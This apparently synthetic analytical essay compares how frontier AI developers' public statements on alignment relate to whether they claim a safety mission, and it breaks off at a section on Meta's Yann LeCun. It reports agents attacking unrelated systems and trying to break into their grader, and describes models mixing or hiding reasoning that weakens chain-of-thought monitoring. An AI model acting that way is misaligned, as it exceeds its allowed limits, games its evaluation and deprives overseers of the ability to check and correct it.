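# AI developers without a safety mission and how they talk about alignment

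## What the comparison tests and which developers it covers

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. They all build similar systems, very large neural networks that learn first from text and other data and then from feedback on their work, until they can write, program and carry out long tasks on their own. But the companies differ widely in how they talk publicly about the dangers of this technology. Some of their leaders have warned that it could end human civilization, others have called such warnings overblown, and a few companies hardly mention the subject.

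One possible reason is that the companies build AI for different purposes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have justified their work partly with a safety rationale, that the world is safer if they build frontier AI than if they leave it to others. Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek mostly have not given this reason, and xAI is a mixed case. A company that gives the safety rationale has tied its reason for existing to particular beliefs about how dangerous AI is and how soon someone can make it safe, while a company that builds AI to sell software has not. If that difference matters, it should show in what the companies say.

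### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. This is hard partly because developers don't write goals directly into a neural network. They reward behavior they like, and training strengthens whatever inside the network produced it, but several different goals could have produced the same behavior. A programming model rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, give the usual names for two ways this goes wrong, reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. In reward hacking, the system exploits a reward that failed to capture what the designer wanted. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward was right, because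 the system may learn a different goal that led to good behavior in training but leads to bad behavior elsewhere.

A company's claim that its model is aligned means little until one knows whom the model is aligned to. Uuk and colleagues call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and developer-aligned if it robustly pursues those its developer intends. A developer-aligned model may refuse a customer's request, so it can look badly aligned to that customer. "Aligned" can also mean that an AI serves humanity as a whole.

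According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper about companies giving their AI research work to AI systems, no company yet has a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals. The paper also reports that standard alignment evaluations have recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A developer can therefore honestly report good test results and still know little about whether its models are aligned.

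People mainly fear that misalignment will lead to loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term for scenarios where advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. AI systems could actively work around the people who oversee them. People could also lose control passively by handing over one decision after another, because competitors do or because the systems seem trustworthy, until nobody understands the decisions well enough to intervene.

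Alignment and control are different. An aligned system stays controllable by its developer, but a misaligned one might too if the safeguards around it are good enough. So a developer can consistently admit that it does not know how to align its future models and say that it can control them, though whether any safeguards would be good enough for a much more capable system is disputed.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and resistance to shutdown, and graded how well each study measured what it set out to measure. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible," which describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is improbable. No study got high marks for carrying over to real-world conditions, and the models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier. Because the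 evidence does not settle whether loss of control will happen, two informed executives can honestly give opposite answers, and temperament and self-interest have more scope to influence what they conclude.

### What the safety rationale commits a company to

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if the careful company stays out of frontier AI, and *q* the probability if it builds. The safety rationale is the claim that *q* is smaller than *p*. The probability *q* has to include any risk the company adds by joining, since one more competitor may push all the others to hurry.

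Now suppose that alignment is easy, so that any competent team would manage it in the ordinary course of making a product. Then *p* is close to zero already, and a careful builder has almost nothing to add. Suppose instead that alignment is so hard that nobody could solve it before superintelligence arrives, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Then *p* and *q* are both close to one, and the careful company is just another route to the same disaster. Only between these extremes is there a gap worth founding a company for. (With stakes this high, someone might think even a tiny gap worth it. But the harm of adding a competitor could easily swallow a tiny gap, and nobody knows how large that harm is.)

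A company that says AI could be catastrophic and builds it anyway has to maintain that alignment is hard enough to need a careful builder, but solvable soon enough for building to make sense. The coupling hypothesis is that a developer's public claims about alignment depend on what it needs to claim to justify building frontier AI.

The hypothesis predicts that companies with a safety mission will avoid saying that the alignment problem is trivial or that nobody can solve it in time. That leaves them a wide range of things to say, including alarming ones. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, one participant in the discussion of *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause would cut the risk from about 40% to 20%. A careful company that could bring about that cut would have an excellent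 reason to exist, even though a 20% risk of catastrophe would remain. Another participant in the same discussion concluded that staff who judge their company only against its competitors, however much harm it does in absolute terms, can justify almost any decision to continue.

The same reasoning applies to stopping. A company whose purpose is to be careful ought to be able to say when it would stop. But by the company's own argument, if it stops alone while others continue, the world goes back to something like *p*. One would therefore expect such companies to publish conditions for stopping that depend heavily on what rivals do.

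A company that never gave the safety rationale needs none of this. It can deny that there is a problem, say nothing, or redefine alignment as something it already does well, such as following the user's instructions. It can even admit that the problem remains unsolved and carry on. The admission may alarm people, but the company never said that its reason for building AI depended on a solution. So the claims of these companies should vary more from one to another, and each company should find it easier to change its mind. Meta or Microsoft could reverse its position on superintelligence without undermining its stated reasons for being in business, whereas Anthropic would have to explain why it was needed if it announced that alignment was easy after all.

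The hypothesis would be weaker if a company with a safety mission called alignment easy or hopeless and kept building, or if companies without a safety mission all called alignment "hard but solvable". It would also be weaker if companies' statements changed with market share or legislation while their reasons for building stayed the same.

Many people have already argued that developers' incentives shape their claims about safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which companies that compete on capability, speed and market position also decide when their own systems are too risky to release, and their safety teams come under pressure to narrow an inquiry or sign off early. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep corporate labs from researching or publicizing findings that would hurt adoption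 or prompt regulators to act against them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superintelligence with present methods would be fatal, make the charge against Anthropic in particular. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to their book, they object that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to cars and airplanes before Congress while putting the chance of a civilization-level catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

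None of this requires anyone to lie. Commenters on LessWrong have described how an incentive can shape a sincere belief. One pointed out under *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* that Anthropic's staff, including those who evaluate the risks, hold equity in the company, and that a pause of months or years could put it out of business. Another observed under *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* that employees often come to see their company's survival as a way of reducing the risk, since a company with more power can do more good. The coupling hypothesis adds that this pressure should push different companies toward different claims, depending on the reason each gave for building AI.

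### Other explanations for the same statements

One rival explanation is that any company selling a product has to make it sound safe. If this alone explains how developers talk about alignment, companies with and without a safety mission should both play down loss of control, above all in documents that investors and customers read. Some evidence supports this. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. None of the top 100 acknowledged the danger of companies racing at the expense of safety. An earlier study of annual filings with the US securities regulator, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), found mostly general or hypothetical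 language. Meta, for instance, described a risk to its own business, warning that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services."

The 15% figure supports only limited conclusions. The same 13 developers acknowledged about eight risks each on average, and admitting that a product may discriminate is unlikely to reassure the public, so they must have a more specific reason than general salesmanship for mentioning some risks and not others. Perhaps investors and lawyers ask about discrimination but not misalignment. The sample also contains only listed companies, so it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic and can't provide the comparison that matters most here.

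A second group of critics believes nearly the opposite, that warnings sell AI. In Fortune's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), the media scholar Michael Serazio argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because a technology that could wipe out civilization can surely handle some work emails. Richard Seymour is harsher in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who talk of extinction are declaring their own work maximally important and diverting attention from damage that AI already does. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) reports the investor Roger McNamee's suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI, under pressure from cheaper Chinese models, want the government to ban competing open-source products in the name of safety.

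The blogger Scott Alexander thinks all of these stories are clearly false. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he points out that researchers with no stake in the companies worry just as much. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The causal story is also doubtful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler one, in which ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the investment then raised concern. Legum also reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dropped plans to list the company that year because of everything happening with AI safety. That would be a surprising result of a sales campaign, but it doesn't rule out McNamee's version, in which the benefit to the companies is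 a ban on rivals.

Still, these replies do not address one version of the marketing theory. In this version, companies sell AI by saying that it is terrifyingly powerful and that their own company can control it, since few customers want a product that will kill them. Those are very nearly the two claims that the coupling hypothesis predicts, so nobody could separate the two theories by studying Anthropic and OpenAI alone. Companies without a safety mission make a test possible because, if fear sells AI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have as much reason to spread it as Anthropic does.

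Another possibility is that the leaders believe what they say and founded companies to match. Alexander has good evidence for this in Amodei's case. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and he voiced concern about an arms race in 2017, while working at OpenAI. Other people worried about alignment have also repeatedly started AI companies and led investment in them. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an earlier post on Alexander's blog, recounts this history with some dismay. If belief explains what leaders say, they should have made their claims before they had companies to defend, and they should stick to them when the incentives change. A company's message should also change when its leadership does.

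But the early record mostly concerns the belief that AI is dangerous, which it shows Amodei held before he had anything to sell. A builder, unlike a worried academic, also needs to believe that someone can solve the problem in time. Here it matters a good deal when a leader began to say so and whether the estimate has shifted. Selection also makes the effect of incentives harder to judge. People who think alignment is hopeless do not found AI companies, so founders will hold convenient beliefs even if incentives never influenced them.

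A company's position in the race could also explain much of how it talks about alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first. A leader may want rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. A company that has fallen behind may want everyone to slow down, or may give its models away and call openness the safer course. A weakness of this explanation is that it is not obvious what each position gives a company an incentive to say. In any version of it, though, a company's message should change when its rank does, and companies of similar rank should sound similar, whatever reasons they gave for building AI.

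Finally, government rules may shape how developers talk about alignment. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models asks them to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control, as Uuk and colleagues note. Mistral therefore has a reason to write about loss of control that is unrelated to its mission. If this explanation is right, such language should appear soon after a rule is introduced, in the kind of document the rule asks for. Companies should also write more like others under the same government than like those that share their ideals.

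### Four questions for every company

"Alignment" is too broad a subject for a fair comparison, because a company can be frank about one part of it and silent about the rest. Four narrower questions are more useful:

- Is loss of control a real risk?
- How hard is alignment?
- Will a solution arrive in time?
- What would make the company stop?

The answer to one question may not indicate the answers to the others. An executive may call loss of control a real risk and never say how hard it would be to prevent. Another may call alignment difficult but expect AI systems to do most of the work on it. The answer about timing then depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next ones more capable. The question about stopping is the most concrete, since many developers now publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities a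 company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company's products also matter most for this question, because a developer that releases open weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify a model, cannot recall the model afterward.

The rival explanations bear on different questions. The marketing explanation mainly concerns the first question, since the danger is the selling point. Law should affect answers to the first and last questions, because regulators ask about risks and procedures and seldom ask a company to forecast scientific progress. The middle two questions are the main test of the coupling hypothesis. For all four questions, silence counts as a separate answer from denial.

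### Which developers have a safety mission

A developer counts as having a safety mission if its founding documents, or the reasons its leaders gave for building frontier AI, include making advanced AI safe. Later conduct does not change the classification. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, still counts even though it has since planned a stock market listing, and Microsoft would not qualify if one of its executives began to talk like Amodei. Otherwise the test would be circular, because anyone could remove disappointing companies from the safety-mission group and then find that the rest talk about alignment in the same way.

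The rule does not depend on whether a company's mission statement is sincere, because the coupling hypothesis concerns what a company has to keep saying, given what it has already said. An insincere founder is under that constraint as much as an honest one. Doubts about sincerity are still fair, since a mission statement is easy to make. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) sets several such statements beside the fact that the labs are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors.

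| Developer | Reason for existing or for building frontier AI | Safety mission |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff started it in 2021 to do safety research on frontier models | Yes |
| OpenAI | Began in 2015 as a nonprofit to steer advanced AI toward the benefit of humanity | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Began in 2010 as a research company aiming at general AI; its leaders have given the safety rationale | Yes, least clearly |
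| xAI | Elon Musk started it in 2023 to understand the universe, after years of warnings about AI | Mixed |
| Meta | A social media company that builds AI for its products and for wide distribution | No |
| Microsoft | A software company that builds AI for its products and customers | No |
| Mistral | Began in 2023 to make efficient, often open models and give Europe a supplier of its own | No |
| DeepSeek | Grew out of a Chinese hedge fund in 2023, with general AI as its research aim | No |

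Two of these placements need justification. OpenAI's charter expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions," which is close to the pure safety rationale. Google DeepMind's public statement describes safety as a way of working and benefit to everyone as the aim, and the company belongs to Alphabet, which had no such purpose, so there is a case for moving it to the second group.

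xAI is hard to classify for a different reason. Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization, and he has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That is half of the safety rationale. Musk has at times suggested the other half, that the world is safer with his company in the race, but xAI's official purpose is scientific curiosity. Assigning xAI to either group would decide by assumption one of the cases that could distinguish the explanations.

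The grouping also overlaps with control by a single person. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI 132 part 2 actively making it worse* observed that one person controls each of Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and suggested that this makes a company's policies more variable. That would also produce the wide spread of claims that the coupling hypothesis predicts. Microsoft and Mistral help separate the two explanations because they have neither a safety mission nor a single owner in control. If such control explains the spread, these two companies should make similar claims.

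## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about alignment

In May 2023 the heads of all three companies with a safety mission, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have long agreed in public that the danger is real, but their leaders have changed a good deal in what they say about how hard alignment is, how long it will take and the conditions for stopping. Most of the change came in the last four months of 2026.

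### Why they say they build it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains Anthropic's founding almost entirely in terms of safety. He recalls wondering a decade ago whether to work on AI at all, and concluding that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. He argues that a company that built carefully and published its safety methods could start a "Race to the Top," in which rivals copy good practices because customers and recruits reward them. In his view, such a company could "reduce the overall risk from AI compared to what it would be" without it.

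He also concedes the main difficulty, which is that the Race to the Top works best when Anthropic is ahead, and being ahead speeds up the whole field. His evidence that the benefit outweighs this harm is mostly about recruitment. He asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. This may well be true, but it gives little indication of how much Anthropic's existence has sped up the field.

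OpenAI's rationale for building AGI is less direct. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against the company's restructuring, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that around 2017 the company saw steady returns from using more computing power and sought far more of it than it had planned. He and his colleagues thought this was the only way to stay at the frontier and so influence what AGI does to the world. The trouble with this argument is that it can justify almost any amount of further scaling, because the frontier keeps moving.

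In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified.

Hassabis has said that when he started Google DeepMind, he hoped the world's best scientists would take the last steps toward AGI together, in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. This explains why he would rather not race but not why the world is safer with Google in the race, so his version of the safety rationale is the least complete of the three.

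### Earlier claims that alignment was solvable

Anthropic set out its early position in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. The company declined to say how hard alignment is and described three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as training on human feedback are already mostly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and economic upheaval. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a serious possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one. Anthropic said that in that scenario it would gather the evidence and sound the alarm.

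Only the intermediate scenario gives a careful company a good reason to build. Anthropic answered that nobody knew which scenario was real, and that researchers needed models near the frontier to find out. It also pointed out that the pessimistic scenario might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, the evidence that ought to make Anthropic stop could arrive too late to be much use.

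OpenAI set a bolder goal in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use enormous computing power to have such systems do the rest. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. It admitted that it had no way yet to control a superintelligent system and might fail. Still, because OpenAI set a deadline, none of the three companies has made a plainer claim that alignment can be solved in time.

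The team lasted ten months of a four-year period that would have ended in July 2027. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams, and people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team never received the computing power it had been promised. In a reply to Leike, printed in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, Altman and Brockman wrote, "There's no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI."

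Google DeepMind did not publish anything comparable until April 2025, and it did not commit to any dates. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of about 145 pages, Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat human extinction as a clear example of the harm they want to prevent. They propose two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, using AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. The second is to assume that training has failed and treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, monitoring it and limiting what it can access.

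Shah and colleagues think AGI by 2030 is plausible, so they favor measures that a company could quickly add to its existing training methods. They also assume that AI will improve without sudden large jumps, which would let researchers find problems in weaker systems first. Their plan covers systems up to about the level of the best human experts, not superintelligence far beyond it. Within those limits, they offer a research program with many open problems. Their paper is the most cautious of the early documents and commits its company to the least.

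At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he appeared with Amodei, Hassabis said the technical problem was tractable if researchers had enough time and worked on it together. He warned that a race between separate projects would make safety harder to achieve. In another interview there, he said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. The idea that alignment can be solved only at a slower pace was therefore already public before Anthropic and OpenAI adopted it.

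### September 2026: alignment may not keep up

In January 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called disaster plausible but not inevitable and warned against both doom and complacency (Semafor). By June he was asking the US government to require tests for loss of control and for automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

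Then Pachocki and Amodei published long essays within a week of each other. Both had in mind an incident earlier in the year in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack these systems, which were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to break into the program that was grading them.

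Pachocki's essay contains the most detailed account of why alignment is hard that any of the three companies' leaders gave that year. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI system tries to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to broad principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or its surroundings unfamiliar. Value alignment is his long-term concern. He thinks the core difficulty is generalization, because smarter systems face situations less and less like those they trained on.

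He describes two ways of training for alignment and a weakness in each. A developer can have an AI grader score the model's behavior against a written set of principles. This works well on average, but only to the extent that the training covers the situations the model later faces. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but ignored other limits that the same values should have implied. A developer can instead steer the model toward the well-behaved characters in the text it learned from. If the model is then trained hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to permit whatever achieves the goal.

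If training can't guarantee alignment, developers need a way to check for it, and Pachocki reports problems there too. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The company tries not to reward or punish this text, so that training doesn't directly teach the model to hide anything in it. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and to other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. Models are also getting better at managing their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it out. Pachocki says his team is becoming less able to rely on the method, though he thinks it may find remedies.

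Pachocki writes that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence." He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." This is a striking admission from a chief scientist, but its wording allows a lab to keep scaling below maximum speed, and even at maximum speed for a little while. Pachocki says OpenAI will voluntarily hold back further scaling "as needed," and he hopes such slowdowns will become common until auditors, governments or international bodies enforce a shared standard.

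He also argues for continuing. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other people's AI. He also thinks alignment research has usually advanced together with AI in general, and that a proper theory of generalization is unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful systems. OpenAI therefore still plans to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment, which is the 2023 plan without the deadline. That same week, according to Fortune (2026), the company said people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems."

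In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) names two things that changed his mind. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had begun to speed up its own development at several companies, including Anthropic. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought a more capable group of agents, no worse aligned than the agents involved, could have done catastrophic damage, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

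He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks researchers could now learn a great deal. He writes that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" and they used it to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei proposes three steps:

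- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, who make it possible to check whether companies keep a promise to slow down. The slowdown itself has to come from agreements among companies and governments, which Anthropic cannot bring about alone.

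### November 2026: limits, waits and doubts

Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's proposal, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). In November OpenAI made its own proposals. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki called for industry-wide limits on AI development. Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick.

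On November 30 Altman and Brockman made this a company position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would have developers show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

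Faisal also quotes a sentence by Altman and Brockman that departs from what the company said in 2023. They write that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding." The superalignment team had treated alignment as the problem to solve before superintelligence could be safe. On the new view, people would still need a limit even if alignment were completely solved.

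The proposal is much less definite about where the limits lie. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on the site ai-today.org, says that OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but leaves open the threshold and what would count as passing. The education writer Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since OpenAI also reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which somewhat weakened its competitive position. But Altman and Brockman say in the same statement that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

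Amodei published his second essay on the same day. He still believes people can build AI safely and make the risks "very small," and he adds in parentheses that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop." He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

This time Amodei also announced delays. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. This wait was an experiment and could get longer. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of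 perhaps 60 to 90 days for all developers.

Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project ran the measures through the group's model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he suspects the model slightly understates the effect. If the 14-day wait lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The legal version would delay it by about two months. These are median estimates from a speculative model, with wide uncertainty, but the model would have to be very wrong for the two-week delay to become the year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

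Lifland doesn't think a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. This is a disagreement about how hard alignment is. If Lifland is right, Anthropic's own measures and a US law together would still leave a large risk.

Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees are more pessimistic than their leaders. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Anthropic's alignment lead had written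 publicly in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe." An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back even when it was costly, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could delay releases.

Both companies evidently employ people who have looked at the internal results and concluded that training should stop, though neither company has adopted that position. People who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and someone can doubt that a model is safe to release without thinking alignment is hopeless.

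By early December 2026 the three companies' answers to the four questions looked like this:

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is loss of control a real risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How hard is alignment? | Hard, but careful builders can make the risk very small | Unsolved at every lab, and perfect alignment might not be enough | Many open problems, but tractable |
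| Will a solution arrive in time? | Much more likely with an extra year or two | Perhaps not at the present pace | Yes, given time and cooperation |
| What would make the company stop or slow down? | Stop if it came to believe safe AI impossible; slow down a little alone and more under law | Hold back "as needed"; shared limits for all | A pause that everyone else joined |

The answers for Google DeepMind come from the 2025 paper and Hassabis's remarks in January, so they may be out of date. Its employees signed the July letter, but their signatures don't commit the company.

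### A retreat or a new justification

OpenAI no longer claims that it will solve alignment by a given date, and Anthropic's Amodei now wants AI to advance more slowly so that alignment can catch up. For both companies, and for Hassabis, solving alignment in time now depends partly on others slowing down.

This can be read as a retreat. In 2023 OpenAI offered a schedule, and three years later its chief scientist warned that alignment might fall behind. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, published in Le Grand Continent, Puel (2026) asked whether Amodei was changing his doctrine. Such admissions expose a company to the obvious criticism that if it doubts it can keep its models safe, it should stop making them. A company that cared only about justifying its work could have kept saying that safety research was on track.

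But the new claim is also very convenient. A company that promises to solve alignment in four years can fail in public, while one that says the problem is solvable if everyone slows down has an explanation ready in case it isn't solved. In the meantime, it has reasons to stay at the frontier: to build defenses, set an example and have a say in any agreement. Pachocki makes this argument almost explicitly when he says that OpenAI is directing its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier, and that he doesn't think greatly accelerating the field is the right choice for researchers collectively.

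In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) applies something close to the coupling hypothesis to Anthropic. He writes that Amodei, its chief executive, "has to take this position" that good practice can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, since nothing else would justify the company's strategy. Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, points to money. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and in Karpf (2026), *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing, which went ahead in November.

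Anthropic proposes that all developers wait 60 to 90 days but has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The length of that delay can't show whether its leaders are honest or merely choosing what suits them, because even a sincere company would have little safety reason to wait long alone. A test announced in advance, with a result that would oblige the company to stop, would be better evidence. Amodei's promise to stop depends instead on what he and his colleagues believe, and they have strong reasons to keep believing that safe AI is possible.

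The evidence so far weakly supports the coupling hypothesis. No leader of the three companies calls alignment easy or hopeless, even now that some employees want to stop training. As the evidence got worse, OpenAI and Anthropic became much more pessimistic, but not so pessimistic that building no longer made sense. However, their reasons for building didn't change in September 2026. The speed of AI progress and the behavior of a group of agents did, and people who simply reported their beliefs would have responded to those changes too. The mission may limit which answers a leader can give, while the evidence still influences which of those answers he gives. The hypothesis would face a harder test if the companies waited for a slowdown that never came, because Anthropic and OpenAI would then have to stop or find a reason to build that didn't depend on having more time.

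## Meta until 2025: Yann LeCun's case that alignment is ordinary engineering

Yann LeCun, the best-known AI scientist at Facebook's owner, Meta, argued for twelve years that advanced AI poses no special danger to humanity. He founded the company's research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 and later became Meta's chief AI scientist. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, but LeCun told the BBC that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous," People Matters reports.

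LeCun accepts that machines will one day surpass people in every domain and agrees that somebody has to make them safe. But he thinks engineers can do this the way they made aircraft safe, by designing carefully and fixing what goes wrong.

### Language models as a dead end

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text so far. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called these models "doomed". He argued that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with *n*. If *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time.

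The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. But a model can correct its own mistakes, and a developer can have it write many answers and pick the best. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun calls the second method a very primitive form of search and says systems that use it are no longer pure language models.

He also thinks text leaves out most of what there is to know about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a 2024 large language model had read. He believes human-level AI will have to learn how the physical world works, mainly by watching it, and in 2024 he thought this would take years to decades.

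This part of his case has held up worst. In the 2024 lecture he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models do badly. By October 2026, he was saying that AI mostly reproduces what people already know, but he made an exception for mathematics and software.

LeCun doesn't think language models are controllable. In a February 2026 post, reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he called them "intrinsically unsafe." He is reassured mostly because he thinks they are too weak to take over, so he has less reason for reassurance whenever they turn out to be stronger than he expected.

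### The robot that fetches coffee

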